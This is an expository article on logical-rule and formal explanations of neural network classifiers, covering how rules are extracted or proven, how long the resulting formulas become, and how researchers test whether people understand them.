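# Whether People Can Understand Logical Rules That Explain Neural Networks, and What Visualisation Adds

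## Rules and pictures as explanations of a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing units, whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the function fits a collection of examples. A network that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a high or a low risk of heart attack, is a classifier. Its features are the measurements it takes as input, such as a patient's age, a cholesterol reading or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. Such classifiers are often accurate, but they do not give reasons for their outputs. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) points out that this may be unacceptable in medicine, industry and the courts. Research in explainable AI tries to supply these reasons, and some of its methods produce logical rules while others produce pictures.

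### What a network computes

The arithmetic of a single unit is simple. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In the most common design it passes the total on if the total is positive, and passes on zero if it is not. For inputs x₁ to xₘ, weights w₁ to wₘ and bias b, the output is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b).

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer has one unit per class and no cut-off at zero. The network's answer is the class with the largest total.

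*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses a heart-attack classifier as a test case. The network is tiny by current standards, with 13 features, 50 units in a single middle layer, and two classes, which makes 750 weights and 52 biases. The paper's classifier for handwritten digits has 784 input pixels, 200 units and ten classes, which makes 158,800 weights.

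Anyone with the file can read every one of these numbers, but a single number means little on its own. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025), a review that covers 132 methods for extracting rules from learned models, distinguishes local from distributed representations. In a local representation, each number measures one identifiable thing, such as a person's age. In a distributed one, a single number is close to meaningless unless the reader considers it together with its neighbours. The representations inside a neural network are mostly distributed.

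*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that computes 2x₁ + x₃. For the input (1, 1, 3), the total is 5, and the unit passes 5 on. For (0, 2, 0), the total is 0, and the unit contributes nothing to later layers. The first feature's effect on the decision depends on whether the unit is active, which also depends on other features, and on the weights in later layers. The weight of 2 therefore does not mean that the first feature counts double in the decision. Each pattern of active and inactive units gives the network a different formula, and the pattern changes from one input to the next.

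Weights explain a model's output poorly even when the model has no middle layer. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a simple linear model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. For much larger models, Anthropic admits on *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page for its research on the insides of its models, that nobody really knows how modern large language models work internally.

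### Rules, and what they explain

A rule states that if the input meets certain conditions, the classifier gives a certain class. An invented example for the heart-attack network is "if age is over 60 and cholesterol is over 300, the class is high risk". *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual vocabulary. A single condition, such as "age is over 60", is a predicate. Predicates joined by "and" form a clause, which is true only when all its predicates are true. "Not" reverses a predicate. Clauses joined by "or" form a longer rule, which applies when at least one clause is true. Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" can be rewritten as clauses joined by "or", though the result is sometimes much longer.

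A rule set is a group of if-then rules that together describe a model. Two rules in a set may apply to the same input and give different classes, so the set needs a way to resolve conflicts. Many systems put the rules in order and use the first one that applies. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that a reader then cannot interpret a rule on its own, because it applies only when none of the earlier rules do.

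A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why a patient was classified as high risk, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all inputs. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) observe in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that a rule set is a global explanation, and the one rule that applies to a given case is a local explanation of that case. Local rules can also be combined into broader ones. In an example from Ciravegna and colleagues, a picture of a face yields "nose and lips, therefore human", and a picture of someone from behind yields "feet and hair and ears, therefore human". Joining the two with "or" gives a rule that covers both pictures.

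Rules have a good reputation because of this tidiness. Fürnkranz and colleagues call it "conventional wisdom" in machine learning that logical models are more interpretable than others, and the 2018 survey lists rules, decision trees and linear models as the small group that the field recognises as interpretable. However, *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites recent work on the need to explain decision trees and rule lists, which suggests that some researchers doubt these models explain themselves.

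### Ways of getting rules from a network

One approach ignores the inside of the network altogether. The researcher feeds it many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a simpler model to imitate them. That simpler model is a surrogate. TREPAN, an early system of this type, grows a decision tree from the network's answers to its queries, and each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is then a rule. The test of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. In symbols, for N inputs,

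fidelity = (number of inputs where surrogate and network give the same class) / N.

Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is agreement with the truth. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) trained a network that classified 94 per cent of cases correctly in breast-cancer data, and derived from it a set of four rules that classified 92 per cent correctly. These two figures don't determine the fidelity. With two classes, the rules and the network disagree only when one is right and the other wrong. If the network's 6 per cent of errors all fall among the rules' 8 per cent, the two agree on 98 per cent of cases. If the errors never coincide, they agree on only 86 per cent, so a surrogate that classifies well can still be a mediocre account of the network.

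Another approach is to extract rules from the network's units and weights. *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on compact networks for small devices, describes two examples: DeepRED, which extracts intermediate rules layer by layer, and ECLAIRE, which does similar work at a larger scale. NeuroLogic, a method by Geng and colleagues, picks out units that respond more strongly to one class than to the others, finds the threshold that best separates the classes, and treats "this unit is above its threshold" as a predicate. Rules extracted from a network's internals are not necessarily exact. On the four benchmarks that Geng and colleagues used, fidelity was 87 to 95 per cent for ECLAIRE's rules and 90 to 93 per cent for NeuroLogic's.

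Researchers can also design a network so that it converts to logic. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) does this with a layer, TELL, that has no negative weights and takes inputs that are either 0 or 1. Suppose a unit has weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5. Its total is positive whenever the weights of the inputs that equal 1 add up to more than 2.5. The first input is enough alone, and the other two are enough only together, so the unit is equivalent to "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)". Rules found this way match the layer exactly. Finding such combinations can take exponentially long in the worst case, although Ragno and colleagues found it feasible in practice. They handle measurements such as age or blood pressure by learning thresholds that turn them into yes-or-no conditions.

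The remaining approach is to prove a rule about an ordinary network. The researcher writes the whole network as a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but that the network puts in a different class from the one the rule predicts. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rule is a formal explanation. It then holds for every input it covers, which measuring fidelity on a sample cannot guarantee.

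### Explanations that people look at

A visual explanation presents information about the network as a picture. The best-known kind is the saliency map, which colours the parts of an input, usually the pixels of a photograph, by their estimated influence on the output. Activation maximisation, as Ciravegna and colleagues describe it, alters an input little by little until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible, and the resulting image represents what the unit detects. Rules can also be shown as pictures, for example as a decision tree chart or a plot of the region that a rule covers. Labbaf and colleagues plot a proven explanation as a polygon on axes of age and cholesterol, lying close along the line where the network's answer changes from low to high risk. Like a rule, a picture can misrepresent the network, or represent it faithfully without helping the viewer understand it.

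### Two opposed claims about logic

Arguments for rules often appeal to how people reason. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), Ragno's article about the layer described above, says that "Logic forms the backbone of how humans explain decisions". It argues that people learn early to reason in logical statements, so a model that yields such statements will seem intuitive and trustworthy. Ciravegna and colleagues add practical advantages: a formula is unambiguous, known algorithms can simplify it, and it can expose a fault in the training data, as when a classifier treats "snow and tree" as "wolf".

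By contrast, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, found the formulas hard to read. They computed proven explanations for the heart-attack and digit networks, using several algorithms that give formulas of different strengths and sizes, and described all the results as "machine-level complex and unreadable logical formulas". Several of these researchers had developed the method they were criticising. Labbaf and colleagues had already listed explanations "too complicated to read" among the problems they met, and in September 2026 Kolárik and colleagues, with a much faster procedure, still reported that the explanations "remain large and complex".

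The two claims are about different kinds of rule. The AIhub article discusses rules like "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)", while Leopardi and colleagues looked at inequalities that relate many raw measurements. The claims could well both be true, because people may explain themselves in logic and still be unable to read most of what logic can express. Neither publication reports a test with readers, so for now both claims rest on the judgement of people who work with logic professionally.

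### The argument

Lipton argued in 2016, before proven explanations of networks were common, that no type of model is transparent by nature if transparency means that a person can work through every step in reasonable time. By that definition, an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same argument applies to exact rules.

1. An exact rule must follow the network's actual decision regions, that is, the sets of inputs to which the network gives each class.
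2. Describing those regions takes many conditions on many features.
3. People cannot work reliably with such formulas.
4. So an exact rule may explain nothing to its reader.

How strongly premise 1 applies depends on what "exact" means. Labbaf and colleagues define a classification rule as a formula that is true of an input if and only if the network gives the class in question. Such a formula has to describe the whole boundary of the region where the network gives that class. A formal explanation guarantees the class whenever it is true, but it may be false for other inputs with the same class, so it only has to stay inside the region. In the extreme case, it lists all 13 values of one patient, which makes it correct but no help with any other patient. The premise therefore applies most strongly to rules meant to cover many inputs.

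Premise 2 is geometric, and it can be checked by counting the equalities and inequalities in the formulas. In the plot of age against cholesterol, the boundary between low and high risk is slanted, so no single cut-off for either feature describes it and the formula has to relate the two. With 13 features there are many such relations. Under the middle settings of their method, the formulas that Labbaf and colleagues computed contained an average of 51 equalities and inequalities for the heart-attack network and 209 for the digits.

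Premise 3 is a claim about people, so it needs experiments on people and cannot be established by counting terms. The conclusion includes "may" because a computer can still use a formula that its reader cannot understand, for instance to check automatically whether a new patient satisfies it. But the formula may not explain anything to the person who asked.

People who want to keep using rules as explanations can try to make them easier to understand in three ways. The first is to shorten the rule set. Alsowail and colleagues cut 14 extracted rules to 4 for breast cancer and 31 to 8 for diabetes without losing accuracy relative to the full rule sets. On the MAGIC benchmark, NeuroLogic needed 6 clauses where ECLAIRE needed about 392, and had slightly higher fidelity. The second is to state the rules in better concepts, as Ciravegna and colleagues and Ragno and colleagues do, so that conditions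 refer to a bird's yellow head rather than the brightness of several hundred pixels. The third is to keep the rule but present it differently, using clearer wording, a table, a diagram or, as Leopardi and colleagues propose, a geometric picture of the region that the formula covers.

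## Exact rules, what they guarantee and how long they get

The argument's first two premises concern the rules, not their readers. They are that an exact rule has to follow the network's decision regions, and that doing so takes many conditions. How far either premise holds depends on which exact rule a researcher asks for, because provably exact rules range from a list of one patient's measurements to a description of everything the network classifies as high risk.

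A formal explanation is a sufficient condition. Let κ(x) be the class that the network gives to input x, and let φ be a formula about the features. Then φ is a formal explanation of class c when

for every input x, if φ(x) holds, then κ(x) = c.

"Every input" means every combination of feature values within their stated ranges, including patients whom nobody has ever examined.

An example small enough to check by hand is a classifier with three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1. The class is "high" when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 1.5, and "low" otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 0.8, 0.2), which adds up to 2, so its class is high. The possible inputs form a cube of volume 1, so the volume of the region a rule covers is the share of possible inputs to which the rule applies.

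### Proof and sampling

The rule "if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.3, the class is high" is right for about 95 per cent of the inputs it covers, but it is wrong for (0.7, 0.6, 0), which adds up to only 1.3. A researcher who tests the rule on 20 random inputs from the region it covers has roughly a one in three chance of seeing no error. A larger sample makes an error easier to find, but a clean result never proves that there is none. The rule "if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, the class is high" can be proved without sampling. Since x₃ cannot be negative, the sum of all three is at least 1.5, so the class must be high.

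The same thing happens with real networks. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tested Anchors, a widely used method that uses sampling to find a part of an image that is almost sufficient for the class. They laid the parts Anchors selected from 100 handwritten digits and 100 traffic signs over other images from the same dataset. With 10 overlays per selected part, the class never changed for 85 per cent of the digits and 72 per cent of the signs. With 1,000 overlays, the figures fell to 37 and 15 per cent.

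VeriX, their own system, gives explanations that are proven to hold, but the proofs cover only small changes to the pixels outside the explanation, at most 5 per cent for digits and 0.5 per cent for traffic signs. The test of Anchors was harsher because it replaced the whole background. The comparison shows that sampling misses failures, but not that a VeriX explanation would still hold with a new background.

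A proven rule also guarantees only what the network will answer, not that the answer is correct. Leopardi and colleagues report that their heart-attack network is 85 per cent accurate, so some patients who fit a proven rule for "high risk" may not be at high risk.

### Abductive explanations

The simplest formal explanation is a list of feature values. An abductive explanation is a list that guarantees the class whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. For the input (1, 0.8, 0.2), the abductive explanation is "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8". These two values add up to 1.8, which is enough to guarantee the class. Neither is enough alone, because the other two features could both be 0. The explanation covers only the inputs (1, 0.8, x₃), which form a line inside the cube, so the covered region has volume 0.

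VeriX finds such a list by going through the features one at a time. At each step it uses a solver to check whether the class could change if this feature, and all those already released, were free to vary. In the small example it might start with x₃, which is released because the class cannot change. Next it tries x₂, and the solver returns the counterexample (1, 0, 0), whose class is low, so x₂ stays on the list. Then it tries x₁, and the solver returns (0, 0.8, 0), so x₁ stays too. The procedure also yields one counterexample for every feature on the list, each showing how the decision could have been different.

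On digit images with 784 pixels, the explanations that Wu and colleagues computed contained 181 pixels and took 175 seconds on average. On traffic signs, the averages were 357 pixels and 854 seconds. The length of an explanation depends a good deal on the order in which the solver visits the pixels. The researchers started with the pixels that least influenced the network's output, and when they used a random order instead, the average digit explanation grew to 294 pixels. Many of the listed pixels are blank background. For a handwritten "2", the list includes dark pixels along the left side, because white ink there could turn the digit into a "0". This is correct and useful to know, but few people would mention it when explaining why the digit is a 2.

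The length of an explanation also depends on how much the features may change. If each feature of the small classifier may change by at most 0.1, the lowest possible sum is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.7, so the class is certain without fixing any feature and the explanation is empty. With a limit of 0.2, the lowest sum is 1.4, and fixing any one of the three features restores the guarantee. Once the limit exceeds 0.5, the explanation must contain both x₁ and x₂. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect in an image of a "0", where every pixel became irrelevant once they limited the changes to 1 per cent. A short abductive explanation may therefore have only a narrow guarantee, and readers need to know the limit to judge its length.

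### Intervals, and relations between features

If an abductive explanation fixes cholesterol at one value, it does not cover a patient whose cholesterol is one unit higher. An interval explanation replaces the fixed values with ranges. For the same input, "x₁ ≥ 0.9 and x₂ ≥ 0.6" guarantees the high class, because the two lower limits add up to 1.5. The rule covers a box of volume 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04.

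Many other boxes would work equally well. In their survey of these methods, *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which starts from an abductive explanation and widens one feature's range as far as possible before moving to the next. They warn that features widened earlier tend to get wider ranges. For the small classifier, widening x₁ first gives "x₁ ≥ 0.7 and x₂ ≥ 0.8", with volume 0.06. Widening x₂ first gives "x₁ = 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.5", with volume 0. Both rules are correct, but someone who saw only the second might conclude that the classifier allows less variation in x₁ than in x₂, when it treats them identically.

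Intervals cannot express this kind of trade-off, in which a high value of one feature makes up for a low value of another. Labbaf and colleagues introduced a more general notion, the space explanation, which can be any formula that guarantees the class, including one that relates features to each other. Here "x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5" is a space explanation. It covers the box "x₁ ≥ 0.9 and x₂ ≥ 0.6" and more, with a volume of 0.125. The full rule, "x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.5", is true exactly when the class is high and covers half the cube.

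The full rule is also the shortest explanation of this decision. It is a single inequality, while the box takes two and covers less than a tenth as much. So premise 2 isn't true of all exact rules. A classifier with a flat boundary has a short exact rule if the rules can include sums of features. If they can include only ranges, no finite list of them describes the slanted boundary exactly. A neural network's boundary usually consists of flat pieces that meet at angles, because each pattern of active and inactive units has its own formula. An exact description has to account for every piece.

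### Getting a formula out of a proof

Labbaf and colleagues derive a formula in four steps from the proof that a particular input must have its class, rather than guessing a formula and then checking it.

1. They write the network as a logical formula, with an equation for each unit. They add the permitted range of each feature and the claim that the network gives some class other than c. Call all of this B. Many inputs make B true, namely all those that the network puts in other classes.
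2. They add the values of one input that the network does put in class c. Call these values A. Now A and B contradict each other.
3. A solver proves the contradiction.
4. From the proof, the solver computes a Craig interpolant, named after the logician William Craig.

An interpolant is a formula I that follows from A, contradicts B, and contains only variables that A and B share. Since it follows from A, it is true of the original input. Since it contradicts B, no input that satisfies it can belong to another class, which makes it a formal explanation. Because A refers only to the input features, the interpolant contains nothing about the network's internal units.

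The steps can be done by hand for the small classifier. A is the condition that x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.8 and x₃ = 0.2. B is the condition that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ < 1.5 and that every feature is between 0 and 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that contradictory linear inequalities can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added up to expose the contradiction. A implies x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.8, which add up to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8. B contradicts this, because x₁ + x₂ + x₃ < 1.5 and x₃ ≥ 0 together give x₁ + x₂ < 1.5.

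This single proof yields several interpolants. One is the inequality derived from A, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8. Another is the negation of the inequality derived from B, which is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Any threshold between the two also works, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.65. Labbaf and colleagues call these three settings "strong", "weak" and "mid", respectively. A stronger formula is harder to satisfy, so it covers a smaller region. The volumes here are 0.02 for strong, about 0.06 for mid and 0.125 for weak.

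They also use two more extreme settings, which keep the inequalities separate instead of adding them up. "Stronger" keeps those from A separate, which gives "x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.8" and a volume of 0. "Weaker" keeps those from B separate and negates them, which gives "x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.5 or x₃ < 0". This is the most general of the five rules. Because x₃ is never negative, the second clause is useless and the rule is equivalent to the full rule.

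### How long the formulas are

Labbaf and colleagues applied the five settings to the heart-attack and digit networks and to a third network, which sorts people into seven levels of obesity using 15 features. The third network has three middle layers of 10, 20 and 10 units. The table gives the average number of terms per formula, where a term is an equality or inequality.

| Setting | Heart attack | Obesity | Digits |
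|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 20.1 | 29.0 | 927.3 |
| Strong | 51.0 | 45.8 | 209.0 |
| Mid | 51.0 | 45.8 | 209.0 |
| Weak | 51.0 | 46.1 | 209.0 |
| Weaker | 198.2 | 64.1 | 67,330.6 |

The solver computed the formulas quickly, in less than half a second per input for the two medical networks and about ten seconds for the digits. At the "stronger" setting, however, the formulas fixed every feature at its original value, so they only restated the input. At the "weaker" setting, the formula for a single digit had more than 67,000 terms.

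Each number in the middle rows equals the number of units in the network's middle layer plus the number of rival classes. The heart-attack network has 50 units and one rival class, which makes 51; the digit network has 200 and nine, which makes 209; and the obesity network has 40 and six, which makes 46. The formulas seem to contain one condition for each unit, to determine whether it is active, and one for each class the network has to reject. If so, their length reflects the size of the network more than the complexity of the region around the input, and the same method would produce about a million conditions for a network with a million units.

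Length is also a poor guide to how much a formula covers. Leopardi and colleagues estimated the size of the covered regions for the heart-attack network by drawing random points and counting how many fell inside. On average, strong formulas covered 0.00077 per cent of the feature space, mid formulas 0.034 per cent and weak formulas 0.35 per cent. The weak formulas covered about 450 times as much as the strong ones, though both averaged 51 terms. With 13 features, even a box that spans 65 per cent of the range of every feature fills only about 0.35 per cent of the space.

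More restricted explanations are much shorter but less general. For the heart-attack network, abductive explanations had 8.1 terms on average and interval explanations 9.3, against 51 for space explanations. The abductive explanations allowed only 38 per cent of the features to vary from their original values and the interval explanations 79 per cent, while the space explanations allowed all of them to vary to some degree. When Labbaf and colleagues compared interval and space explanations of the same input, neither region contained the other, so the space explanations are not better in every respect.

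### Shortening a formula without losing the proof

If most of the 51 conditions are left over from the proof, it should be possible to delete them. Labbaf and colleagues take a formula whose conditions are joined by "and", remove conditions, and check that the rest still contradicts B. The shorter formula is still a formal explanation, and it is more general because an input has fewer conditions to meet.

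A quick version of this procedure cut the strong heart-attack formulas from 51 terms to 44.6. An exhaustive version, which stops only when no more terms can be removed, cut them to 3.8. More than 90% of the terms were therefore unnecessary, which weakens premise 2 considerably for this network. The weak formulas, which cover more to begin with, came down to 6.4 terms.

But the exhaustive version took about 17 seconds per input, compared with 0.04 seconds for the original formula. On the obesity and digit networks, it failed to finish within the two hours the researchers allowed for each dataset of 50 inputs. For the digits, even the quick version ran out of time at every setting except "stronger", where it removed nothing. The obesity network has only 40 units in its middle layers, so the method reaches its limits even on small networks.

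Nor is a formula with four terms necessarily simple. Each term can be a weighted sum of all 13 features, so four of them may contain some 50 numbers. Labbaf and colleagues give a pair of formulas that shows what the term count leaves out:

- 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 7, and x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, and x₃ = 1
- x₁ ≥ 3, and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, and x₃ = 1

The two formulas are equivalent. Substituting 1 for x₃ in the first gives the second. Both have three terms, but in the second the reader can see at once that x₁ must be at least 3. The researchers produced this tidier version with a strategy of choosing the features they care about, holding the rest at their original values, and generalising only the chosen ones. This loses any information about the features held constant.

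Labbaf and colleagues tried to simplify the raw formulas with the built-in commands of two standard solvers, Z3 and cvc5, but found them insufficient. So for these networks, premise 2 is true of what the method produces, but less clearly true of what it could produce given enough time.

### Looking for the smallest explanation

One way to keep exact rules short is to search for the shortest one, as several papers from 2026 do for abductive explanations. This is difficult because a "minimal" explanation is not always a "minimum" one. An explanation is minimal if dropping any of its features would lose the guarantee, but a different set of features might still be smaller. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features. Fixing x₂ and x₃ together guarantees the class and neither is enough alone, so the pair is minimal. Yet fixing only x₁ also guarantees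 the class. A procedure like VeriX can stop at the pair and never find the shorter explanation.

Finding the minimum means searching among sets of features. With 13 features there are 8,192 sets. Labbaf and colleagues' solver took 0.08 seconds to run the 13 checks behind an average abductive explanation, so at that rate it could check every set in under a minute. With 784 pixels, the number of sets has 237 digits. Faster searches exist, but Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that for ordinary networks the worst-case number of checks still grows exponentially with the number of features. Each check is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

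They get around this by changing the network. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Because the features do not interact, one can work out separately how far each could push the score towards a different classification if it were free to vary, and then release the features with the smallest effect first. The small classifier is of this type. Its input adds up to 2, which is 0.5 more than the classification requires. Releasing x₃ could lower the sum by 0.2, releasing x₂ by 0.8 and releasing x₁ by 1. Only x₃ can be released without risking a drop of more than 0.5, so "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8" is the smallest possible explanation, not just a minimal one. Once the features are ranked, the number of further checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

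For linear models, the ranking takes little more than sorting the features. Fernandes and Rocha (2026) extended the method in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* to linear models that can give no answer when a case is too uncertain. Explaining why a model gave no answer is harder, because the score must stay between two limits instead of on one side of a single limit, and the resulting problem is NP-hard. Their method was still faster on ten datasets than an earlier one that did not guarantee the smallest explanation.

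Additive models give up accuracy for this, because they cannot represent a case in which cholesterol matters more at some ages than at others. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, November 2026) proves that allowing interactions among even a fixed, small number of features makes finding the smallest explanation as hard, in the worst case, as it is for an unrestricted network.

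They also found two ways to avoid this problem. The simpler one applies when features interact only within small, separate groups. The method can then treat each group as it would a single feature in an additive model, and it still finds the smallest explanation.

The other option is a stricter test. Suppose x₂ appears in two parts of the model. When x₂ is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so x₂ can safely be left out of the explanation. But the stricter test allows x₂ to be 0 in the first part and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4, so x₂ stays in. Explanations found this way are always correct but may be longer than necessary.

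Refaeli and colleagues tried both on nine datasets, limiting changes to a distance of 0.1. For models with small separate groups, their explanations were smaller on average than the feature-by-feature method's on all nine datasets. On German credit data, their explanations contained 31 per cent of the features, compared with 66 per cent, and took about three and a half minutes instead of 51. On breast-cancer data, both methods' explanations were already small, at 1.6 and 2.4 per cent of the features. When they allowed up to four features to interact, the search became substantially harder to complete.

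This work partly addresses the complaint about length, but it only helps people who are free to choose the model, not those who must explain an existing network. Even the smallest abductive explanation is still a list of fixed values. In the small example it has volume 0, while the single inequality x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.5 covers half of all inputs.

### Larger networks

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with current models. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, about six million times as many as Labbaf and colleagues' digit network. Researchers have since produced proofs for larger networks, but the explanations have tended to get longer.

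When exact checking becomes too slow, researchers turn to approximate checkers, which return either "proved" or "unknown". If the result for a feature is "unknown", that feature has to stay in the explanation, whether or not it matters. When Wu and colleagues switched to an approximate checker, the time per digit fell from 175 to 106 seconds, but the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331.

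Interpolation has a different limit, the number of layers in the network. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged the digit images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, the running time of their method stayed fairly stable, while that of VeriX rose steeply because VeriX checks every pixel separately. When they added layers to the network instead, their own method slowed down more.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, uses approximate bounds to release many pixels from an explanation at once, and can then use an exact checker to complete the explanation. On a digit network with two layers of 10 units, its explanations averaged 224 pixels, compared with 280 for an improved version of VeriX. On a seven-layer network that sorts colour photographs of 1,024 pixels into ten classes, exact methods ran out of time or memory. The main stage of FAME took about 32 minutes per image and released 476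 pixels on average, and the complete procedure released 241. In both cases, more than half of the pixels remained in the explanation on average.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) covers the largest networks so far, with hundreds of thousands of units. For one digit and a network with about 230,000 units, the standard explanation covers a large part of the image, and the paper calls it "too large to be meaningful". The paper therefore sorts the pixels into three groups: those that the checker proved irrelevant, those for which it found a change that alters the class, and those it could not decide. The pixels in the second group take up only a small part of the image and suggest how the digit could turn into a different one. They are much easier to interpret than the full explanation, but fixing them alone does not guarantee the class.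 The undecided pixels must also stay fixed, and these are what made the standard explanation too large.

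## What it means to understand an explanation, and how this is tested

Whether people can work reliably with exact formulas depends on the task. When researchers call a rule "human-understandable", they may mean that people can read it, can use it to predict the network's answers, or only find it convincing. In experiments, people often do one of these without the others.

### Kinds of understanding

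The invented rule for the heart-attack network is "if age is over 60 and cholesterol is over 300, the class is high risk". The table lists the abilities a researcher might test, with a question about this rule for each.

| Ability | Example question |
|---|---|
| Reading the rule | Do both conditions have to hold, or is one enough? |
| Simulation | A patient is 65 and has a cholesterol level of 320. Which class will the network give? |
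| Verification | Someone reports that the network classified this patient as low risk. Can that be right? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | If the patient's cholesterol were 290, would the rule still guarantee "high risk"? |
| Validation | Is "high risk" an acceptable answer for every patient who fits the rule? |
| Decision-making | Should this patient have more tests? |
| Plausibility and satisfaction | Is the explanation convincing? Does it tell you enough? |

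*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines simulation, verification and counterfactual tasks in roughly this way. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a harder counterfactual task, in which people have to work out what would need to change for the model to give a different answer. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) studies validation. Participants saw formal constraints on a robot's movements and judged whether every plan that met the constraints would win a game.

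Validation is harder than simulation because a simulation task concerns one input, while a validation task concerns every input the rule covers, and a single bad case makes the rule unacceptable. Suppose a nurse passes the simulation task by correctly predicting "high risk" for each patient who fits the rule. The nurse then fails the validation task by approving the rule for use in a clinic without thinking of a 61-year-old with high cholesterol who fits the rule, but whose other 11 measurements are so good that no cardiologist would call the patient high risk.

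Formal explanations also cause a problem for simulation tasks because they are only sufficient conditions. If the patient's cholesterol is 290, the rule does not apply, and the right answer is "I don't know". A test that only allows "high" or "low" cannot be used to distinguish careful readers from confused ones in such cases. Rule sets that cover every input do not have this problem.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found people who passed one test and failed another. Their 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would put each of a series of irregular curves in class A or class B. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured overlay showed participants where to look. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then did 20 more without it.

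Of the 51 people who had fully correct overlays, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of these 23 described the peaks and valleys. Nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. In a group whose overlays were slightly out of place, nine of the 17 people who described the rule correctly predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mismatch between predictions and descriptions may come from the difficulty of putting a visual pattern into words. A brief mention of "peaks" could also count as a correct description.

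### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by how close they come to real use.

- In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of an explained model, while the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. An important comparison is how much an explanation from another person would have helped.
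- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as simulation. They need not be experts, which makes it easier and cheaper to recruit enough of them, and the researcher can control conditions such as time pressure.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores the explanation on a measurable property, such as its length.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property being measured matters to them. They also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. The term counts that Labbaf and colleagues reported for their formulas are functionally-grounded measures, as is fidelity.

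Length became the usual stand-in for understanding partly because the psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which suggests that an explanation should have few parts. But an item can be a "chunk" of several smaller things. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, a cardiologist may recognise five measurements as one familiar syndrome, while a patient sees five numbers. Counting symbols therefore doesn't measure the load on memory unless one knows what the reader treats as a unit.

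The other reason is that experiments with people take time and money and usually need ethical approval, whereas a computer can count the terms in thousands of candidate rules and keep the shortest. Once researchers accept length as the measure, they can use ordinary optimisation to make explanations more understandable. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the sampling method that Wu and colleagues later tested on images. The paper favours short rules because they probably apply to more inputs and take less effort to understand.

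These are reasonable grounds for trying short rules first, but they don't show how well a reader understands a rule of a given length. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, the kind of complexity mattered as well as the amount. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did.

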